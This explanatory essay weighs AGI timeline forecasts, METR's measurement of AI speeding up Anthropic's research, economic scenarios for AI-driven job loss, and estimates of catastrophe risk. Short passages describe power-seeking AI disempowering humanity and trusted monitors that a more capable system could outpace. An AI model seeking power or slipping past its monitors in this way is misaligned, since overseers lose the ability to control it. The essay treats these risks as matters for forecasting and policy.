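In August the forecasters switched to a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the speedup, because a speedup of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the extra reaches 4 after 18 months, and engineers work five times as fast. The forecasters still have to guess how large a speedup corresponds to full automation.

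METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave these forecasters something closer to a direct measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

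Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The measure also covers only well-specified tasks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI adds 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18 instead of 1.9, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). With a pace of 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

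In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

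To turn a measured pace into a date, forecasters have to assume what the pace will be in future. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old rate of progress. If the rate stays at 1.9 times the old one, AGI is a little over five years away. If the extra 0.9 doubles every year, it is less than three years away. If the rate is really 1.4 times the old one and stays there, it is about seven years away. One assessment of one company can therefore support an early date or a fairly late one, and METR's measurement can't show which assumption is right.

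The AI Futures Project expects the acceleration to continue. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues reported that every forecaster in the group now expects such a researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the speedup in the *AI 2027* scenario.

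### Where forecasters stand at the end of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, moved to a much earlier forecast in the same month. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil remains much more cautious, with a median forecast of 2040.

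| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's criteria | About 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Agreement that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
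| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Agreement that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years before a panel agreed that affordable AI outperformed top professionals in every office job. The dates of the forecasts also matter, because the LEAP panelists answered six months before METR's assessment.

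The remaining disagreement is about what the evidence means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil considers benchmarks weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing human work. Both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Other sceptics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that language models lack something essential, including a model of how the world works, and that human-level AI needs a different design. If they are right, extending the trend for language models won't predict when human-level AI will arrive.

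### How much weight a date can bear

Sarma and colleagues consider the methods for forecasting AGI immature. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because no forecast of it has resolved. Benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release, as models approach the maximum score or are trained on the questions. Cotra's model and a later model of AI-accelerated research have influenced many people's expectations, but no independent group has systematically replicated them or tried to find where they fail.

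People can check smaller forecasts, and the results are mixed. In the spring LEAP wave, experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Experts in an earlier wave gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter gave 30% or less. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, settled that question in November 2026.

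Forecasters who expected fast progress have also had to revise their predictions. When the best time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra withdrew this forecast as too low, because the next model had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months later. By late November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the forecast Cotra had withdrawn. That figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so it's hard to say which of Cotra's two judgements was better.

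Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. Four months later they found that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the same scenario. Both findings could be true, because the first covers a range of predictions for 2025 and the second covers a single company's research in late 2026.

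Forecasters' past accuracy is little help in deciding whom to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, only some of which concerned AI. In Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

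Sarma and colleagues still consider the overall direction robust. Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models based on computing power have all moved earlier over the past few years, under several definitions of AGI. Specific dates are much weaker evidence because they vary so much with the definition and the method. That seems right, but the agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Survey respondents read about METR's chart, the AI Futures Project built its model on it, and several well-known forecasts changed within days of the same METR assessment. If METR's measurements turned out to be misleading, many forecasts that seem independent would be wrong for the same reason.

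A funder choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one has reason to give early arrival more probability than in 2023, because forecasts have moved earlier. That shift doesn't justify making different plans for 2027 and 2029, because choosing between those dates depends on how fast AI will accelerate its own development, and forecasters have about one year of data on that.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. A prediction that AGI is near may attract investment that brings it nearer. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and those that spend the most often make the boldest predictions, so the spending isn't the independent evidence for early dates that people sometimes take it to be. An alarming forecast can delay AGI if it persuades governments to intervene. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately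 slows development, so if governments impose a pause next year and no superhuman AI researcher appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

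## How the severity of disruption is forecast

Planners who distrust timelines and set priorities by severity instead still need a forecast, because AI hasn't yet caused anything like the disruption they fear. Economists forecast the effects on jobs and wages with models of the whole economy. No comparable model exists for extinction or loss of control, so forecasts of those rely mostly on judgement.

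*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the most detailed economic models to work out what the US economy would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. It doesn't say which set is most likely. Anthropic, which develops and sells AI, published the model in September.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version for the public, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, so that task stays as it is. AI can help the nurse write discharge instructions, and it might completely take over charting vital signs and ordering supplies. AI may also create new tasks, such as checking an AI system's ranking of incoming patients by urgency.

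To get from one nurse to the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues choose five numbers for each scenario:

- the share of all work that AI could do;
- how much of that work people actually use it for;
- how much more productive it makes that work;
- how much of the work AI does alone instead of helping a person;
- how many new tasks appear for each one that AI takes over.

These assumptions apply only to knowledge workers, the people in management, professional, sales and office jobs who make up 62% of the American workforce. The table shows the assumptions as numbers of tasks for every 100 that knowledge workers do now.

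| Out of 100 knowledge-work tasks in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| People use AI for | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| AI does alone | 3 | 14 | 43 |
| New tasks for people | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If the nurse's work were typical, AI would automate 43 of every 100 knowledge tasks in the extreme scenario, help with five more and create no new ones. The number of knowledge workers would fall by less than 43%, because people would move to the tasks that remain. Of every 100 tasks people do across the economy, 62 are knowledge work. Automating 27 of those would leave 35 knowledge tasks and 38 others. If the same workforce spread evenly over those 73 tasks, the share of workers in knowledge jobs would drop from 62% to 48%, a fall of a little over a fifth. The full model gives a fall of 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030.

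The people who lose those jobs don't find others immediately. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the model assumes that in normal times, effort spent looking for a job outside knowledge work is 17% as effective as effort spent looking inside it. Korinek and colleagues estimated that figure from employment records. In the extreme scenario they assume 4%, which is a guess, because AI hasn't displaced enough people for anyone to measure it.

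Two groups of occupations are also too few to describe a real labour market. For example, Korinek and colleagues count healthcare practitioners, including nurses, as knowledge workers, but Anthropic's public version lists nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

### Three versions of 2030

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
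| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years, and few people would notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did at the height of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, and unemployment rises by less than one percentage point.

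In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a whole therefore receive about the same amount as they would without AI, and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. According to an NPR story on the model, published by Michigan Public (2026), nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

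Korinek and colleagues calculate that a government could restore knowledge workers' lost income with a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together, and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no country has ever made a transfer of that size in response to new technology. The same technology could therefore cause a manageable shock or a disaster, depending on whether a country compensates its workers.

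Severity also depends on features of the economy that have little to do with AI. If wages adjust instantly in the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay is 42% lower than it would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If wages hardly adjust, their pay is 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% are unemployed. The supply of capital matters just as much. When the economy can easily add machines and data centres, the average wage rises by 30%, and when it can't, the average wage falls by 9%. Nobody knows which of these assumptions are right for a change this large.

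### What 10,980 Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see which scenario the public's expectations fit. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The survey had no questions about GDP or unemployment. The economists then put each person's answers into the model.

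The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expects people to use it for only 40% of the work it can do. Respondents typically expect a displaced worker to search for about eight months, compared with three in normal times. For the hardest task, making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39% expect AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% say it never will.

These answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. The answers from the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3% to 19%. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and they may not be typical of the other respondents.

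The survey measures what people believe, and the public was among the groups that most underestimated recent AI progress in Benjamin Todd's comparison. If people still underestimate what AI will be able to do, their answers understate the disruption, unless they overestimate how quickly employers will adopt AI.

### The timeline inside a fixed year

The model's three scenarios differ largely because AI improves at a different speed in each, even though they all describe 2030 and so seem to vary the size of the disruption while holding the date constant, as people who care about severity want. The economists estimate that AI could do 14% of all work in mid-2026. By 2030 the share is 20%, 30% or 50%, depending on the scenario.

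Extending Korinek and colleagues' growth curves beyond 2030 gives a timeline for each of their three scenarios. AI can do half of all work by 2030 in the extreme scenario, by about 2034 at the substantial scenario's pace, and by about 2045 at the modest scenario's pace. They stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, so the two later dates are only illustrations. Even so, the dates show that choosing a scenario means taking a position on much the same question that divides the AI Futures Project from the LEAP experts.

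Anthropic acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, which is the feedback loop behind the earliest AGI forecasts. The model doesn't include this loop. It does include faster research in general, but this adds well under 1% to workers' productivity by 2030, because physical work such as running experiments still holds research back. The model can account for gains from AI improving AI only through its assumptions about what AI can do and how productive it is.

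Some assumptions change how severe the disruption is without changing how fast AI advances. Korinek and colleagues tried a case with the same capabilities, adoption and productivity gains as the substantial scenario, but in which AI mostly works alone and creates no new tasks, displaced workers struggle to change occupation, and capital is hard to expand. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating knowledge workers would take 84% of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 but disagree about whether most workers will be worse off.

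### Objections from economists

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people expect from AI, and it ties its policy recommendations to the severity of job losses. Korinek also works for the company. This matters less than it might because the model's equations and settings are public, so anyone can change them and rerun it.

Eighteen economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms it hasn't yet dealt with. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that AI might speed up technological progress much more than the model allows for.

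Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers, which makes the disruption look milder than it would be for them. In the extreme scenario, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, which is a third higher than it would have been without AI. In earlier studies, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10–20%.

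Ben Moll, one of the eighteen, published a broader criticism with Alex Imas on 9 September. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would need five things at once:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap;
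- somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the value;
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself improve explosively.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, AI makes a task 2.2 times as productive, and the share of spending that goes to that task falls by about a third. People spend a larger share of their money on things AI hasn't made cheaper, and output of those things grows slowly. Charles Jones, who helped build the model, calls such bottlenecks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. An office computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but office workers' productivity has risen far less.

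The model leaves out the third condition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, notes that it calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cause others to lose theirs, and Korinek and colleagues accept that they can't represent this. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would also raise the share of output that goes into investment, so the consumer market might become too small to reward further innovation in AI. Weak demand could therefore lead to slower growth and higher unemployment than in the extreme scenario.

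Moll has bet on the first half of that. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. MacAskill's side would profit on average if the chance were above 20%, so its members could take the bet even if they thought explosive growth unlikely. Under the extreme scenario, they would win the bet by the start of 2030.

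Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is close to the rate in the substantial scenario. At 4.7% a year, the economy doubles in 15 years. So even economists who dismiss explosive growth expect a large change, and the disagreement that matters for planning is between the substantial and extreme scenarios.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Other economists expect far less. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) compares Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Korinek, whose earlier scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. The article's figure of a 25-fold difference compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Ten years of 18% growth would make the economy more than five times as large.

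Acemoglu bases his estimate on a distinction between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, have a clear measure of success, so AI can learn them quickly. Hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire, depend on context, and it may take years to find out whether someone did them well. Acemoglu thinks AI will do little for hard tasks and affect only about 5% of output. Similarly, in the modest scenario, people use AI for 4% of the economy's tasks.

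Korinek thinks tasks vary in difficulty by degrees, and that AI will gradually take on harder ones. In a 2024 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If AI eventually does every task that people can do, wages collapse even as output soars.

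The 2026 model can't produce a permanent wage collapse, because it assumes that AI never takes over physical work. Once displaced workers have all found new jobs, everyone earns the same wage, and that wage is usually higher than it would have been without AI. Severity includes how long the harm lasts, so this assumption may matter more than anything in the table for 2030. A forecaster who expects capable robots has much more reason to take the wage collapse seriously.

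Korinek and Suh's wage forecasts also rest on explicit assumptions about timelines. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek explains that one of their scenarios continues past trends, while transformative AI emerges in 5 years in the second and in 20 years in the third.

Economists also disagree about how fast businesses will adopt AI. OECD forecasters expect regulation, liability and licensing to slow adoption, and put the gain from AI at about 0.5% a year or less, while Goldman Sachs expects 1.5%. Economists disagree further about how AI will affect research. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in Epoch AI's model may exceed 20% a year once AI automates about 30% of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does nearly that share of the work, but growth is 15%.

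In its *AI and Growth* survey, the Clark Center asked panels of American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years, and about half were uncertain.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of disruption is among young workers. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes research which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while that of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The researchers attributed the decline to AI, because it is best at the simple tasks that employers usually give to beginners.

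AI doesn't explain the timing of the decline very well. Hamel and Zanini also cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it. AI may explain much of the later decline, but higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring began at about the right time to explain the earlier part.

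Broader studies have found little effect on workers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of chatbot use with employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or working hours in occupations exposed to AI. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the US labour market so far as relatively muted.

Layoffs attributed to AI are also few by national standards. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly 0.1% of the American labour force. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor, or too low, because it misses companies that stop hiring graduates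 without laying anyone off.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. In all three scenarios, unemployment is about 4% at this stage, because they start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. The November figure is therefore no reason to prefer the modest scenario, even though it is close to that scenario's 3.9% rate for 2030.

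### The chance of catastrophe

Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, as economists usually do. Estimates of those risks come from asking people, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. They asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The median was 10%, although the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. Many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind, just as they probably had no settled date in mind when the survey asked about AGI.

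In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts spent months exchanging arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The groups' forecasts hardly converged during the tournament. Both groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions, so that accuracy gives no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

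Another method is to break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
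| Developers can build sufficiently capable AI that plans and acts by 2070 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. Splitting the question into steps lets readers see where they disagree, but small differences at each step compound. Someone who put each step ten percentage points higher, with the last at 100%, would get about 13%. The first step is also a timeline forecast. Raising it from 65% to 95%, as many people now would, increases the total from 5% to 7.5% without changing any belief about how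 dangerous AI is.

The highest recent estimates come from people who build AI. Nolan reports that three Anthropic researchers put the chance that AI kills all of humanity within a decade above 10%. *AISN #81* (September 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in that range but judged current models low-risk. These researchers know the technology well, but people worried about extinction are more likely to take such jobs and to speak publicly about the danger.

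The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly over the period to 2100. The Anthropic researchers' figure is at least 200 times as high. Part of the gap may reflect AI progress since 2022, but no later evidence has settled which figure is more accurate.

A disagreement this large can change what a government should do. In the earlier comparison of a retraining scheme, a testing institute and a shutdown plan, the severe case had a 10% probability and stakes ten times those of the moderate case. With those stakes, the retraining scheme is worth the most until the probability of the severe case reaches about 17%. If the stakes were a hundred times those of the moderate case, the shutdown plan would become worth more than the retraining scheme at a probability of about 2%. That is between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction.

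### Is severity the firmer guide?

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues rate how much decision-makers can rely on various signals about AI. They rate both forecasts of economic impact and predictions of specific dates "low". Economists and AI researchers disagree about the impact, and nobody has a good understanding of how AI will spread.

Published estimates of severity vary at least as much as the forecast dates, and the more severe ones usually assume that AI improves quickly. This undermines the claim that planners should rely on severity because dates are too uncertain. Someone who rejects a forecast of AGI by 2030 as guesswork can't then rely on the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI can do 80% of knowledge work by the same year.

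The weaker claim that even a modest probability of enormous harm justifies preparing still holds. The pattern of economic disruption also varies less across the three scenarios than its size does. In all three, output rises, knowledge jobs shrink, other jobs grow and labour's share of income falls. A government can reasonably expect office workers to need help before electricians do, even if it can't predict how many will need it.

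Economic severity also has a practical advantage over the date of AGI, because governments already measure much of it. Officials can see unemployment among knowledge workers rise from 3% to 5% without agreeing on what AGI is, and can revise their plans before it reaches 18%. The chance of extinction can't be measured this way, so planners who put severity first have to act on estimates of it that range from less than 1% to more than 10%. There may be no smaller disaster beforehand from which they could learn which estimate is right.

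## Whether earlier arrival also means worse disruption

The most severe economic forecasts are also the ones with the fastest AI progress. If every harm followed this pattern, planning by date and planning by severity would partly overlap, because a forecast of early arrival would also be a forecast of severe disruption.

Early arrival and severe disruption could go together for two reasons. Early arrival may be a sign that AI is easy to improve, in which case it will probably keep improving quickly after it matches people. It may also do harm directly, by leaving less time to prepare. The difference matters to a government considering a five-year delay, which would give it five more years to prepare but wouldn't make AI any harder to improve.

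### Why an early date is bad news

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* shows how one cause can produce both an early date and a fast takeoff. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. His best guess is that the second point requires 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as the first, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

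Suppose AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 100 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that AI arrives in two years and AGI follows four years later. If it grows threefold a year, that AI arrives in about four years and AGI follows about eight years later. A forecaster who expects faster growth therefore has to expect both an earlier start and a shorter takeoff.

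But an early start is evidence of a fast takeoff only if the forecaster expects it because progress is fast. The forecaster might instead expect it because AI able to do 20% of tasks doesn't need much more effective compute than we have today. If effective compute triples each year and this AI needs only ten times today's level, it arrives in about two years, but AGI still takes another eight.

Forethought gives another reason to expect earlier arrival and worse disruption to go together. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Researchers can test a change to software in days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. AI will probably automate the faster processes first. If better software alone is enough, AI could arrive early and then improve extremely quickly. If AI also needs new factories and robots to build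 them, it will probably arrive later and improve more gradually.

A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and better tools. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI system rely on weaker systems that people already trust to monitor it, protect important computers from it and help with alignment research. A monitor that is slightly less capable than the system it watches may catch many problems. If capabilities jump, the best trusted monitor may be too weak to interpret the new system's behavior.

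Forethought expects extra time to help most with dangers that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics, and least with the corruption of people's values. More time may not always reduce the risk of war, which could be highest at an intermediate pace of takeoff, when a rival has time to start a war but not to agree on terms. In a very sudden takeoff, one country might gain an overwhelming advantage before its rival noticed any reason to attack, while a very slow one gives both time to negotiate a treaty.

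### The same jobs lost in 3 years or in 30

The pace of job loss can matter more than the total. In a hypothetical country with 30 million workers, AI eventually takes over 9 million jobs. People work for 40 years, and the affected jobs have equal numbers of workers at every age, so 225,000 of these workers retire each year. Employers stop hiring for these jobs and lay off the youngest workers first, and everyone laid off takes eight months to find other work.

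| | Automation over 30 years | Automation over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Retirements from those jobs each year | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| Workers laid off each year | 75,000 | 2,775,000 |
| Out of work at any time | 50,000 (0.2%) | 1,850,000 (6.2%) |

Automation that is ten times as fast puts 37 times as many people out of work. Over 30 years, retirement absorbs three quarters of the losses, and students can see which careers to avoid. Over three years, almost everyone affected has to find a new job mid-career. The 6.2% is also too low, because nearly two million people looking for work at once would take longer to find it. If the average search took 18 months, about 14% of the workforce would be unemployed.

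The calculation gives the same result whatever year automation starts. A country that automated these jobs between 2050 and 2053 would suffer just as much as one that did so between 2027 and 2030, unless it had used the extra time to prepare. The date of AGI matters to these workers only to the extent that it predicts how quickly employers will replace them.

### Waiting has dangers too

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk to examine why delaying AI as long as possible might not be best. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from being in a vulnerable position and builds up for as long as the position lasts. Step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and humanity faces it once, no matter when the transition happens. Delay can reduce the step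 risk if people use the time to make AI safer, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A year of alignment research might reduce that chance by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Waiting also carries risk, which McAleese estimates mainly from figures in Ord's *The Precipice*. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, so even a thousand-year delay would add only about three points.

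Other new technologies add much more risk. McAleese estimates an about 8% chance that engineered pandemics and other dangerous inventions will cause an existential catastrophe this century. A well-aligned superintelligence could help people handle those technologies safely, which is an argument for developing it before they arrive. The risk added by a year's delay depends on when the 8% risk occurs, so the table gives one version that spreads it over the whole century and another that concentrates it in a single decade.

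| Effect of waiting one more year | Change in existential risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another year of alignment research | −1 |
| Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage | +0.003 |
| Other new technologies, with the 8% spread over a century | +0.08 |
| Other new technologies, with the 8% packed into this decade | +0.8 |

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile in every case, but only barely if all the danger from other technologies falls in the next ten years. The result depends on the guess about alignment research, which nobody can check. If a year of research reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, that reduction would barely exceed the added risk from other technologies, even with the 8% spread over a century.

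The estimates in *The Precipice* also predate AI that can help somebody design a pathogen. Forethought worries that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous because AI could help make a biological weapon but could not yet prevent its use. McAleese uses a 1-in-30 risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century, which comes to about 0.03 percentage points a year. AI would have to make that risk about 30 times as high to cancel out a full percentage point from alignment research. The figures in the table count only existential catastrophes, so a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not change them. Someone who cares about such disasters for their own sake has more reason to want the dangerous period to be short.

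Computing power also grows while humanity waits. Suppose the first superintelligence would cost $10 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. Only a few companies and governments could afford it now, but in ten years it would cost about $10 million, which many universities and criminal groups could raise. McAleese thinks that more competitors would make a race more reckless and an agreement harder to reach, and that the smaller ones might have no safety staff.

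A ban on superintelligence could have the same effect if chips kept improving while it was in force. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that a moratorium might leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ended. But the moratorium might also become normal and discourage companies from buying chips they couldn't fully use. Governments could also extend the restrictions to the handful of firms that make essential chipmaking equipment.

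Some people hope that AGI will arrive early but improve slowly, because they think an earlier AGI would have fewer idle chips to expand into. One objection is that companies are still building data centres rapidly, so an AI that arrived next year could expand into a lot of new capacity. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* accepts that short timelines can go with gentler takeoffs, but warns that greater investment, which brings the date forward, can backfire. A pause can backfire in a similar way if it mostly holds back software.

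### Powerful AI in a slow-moving world

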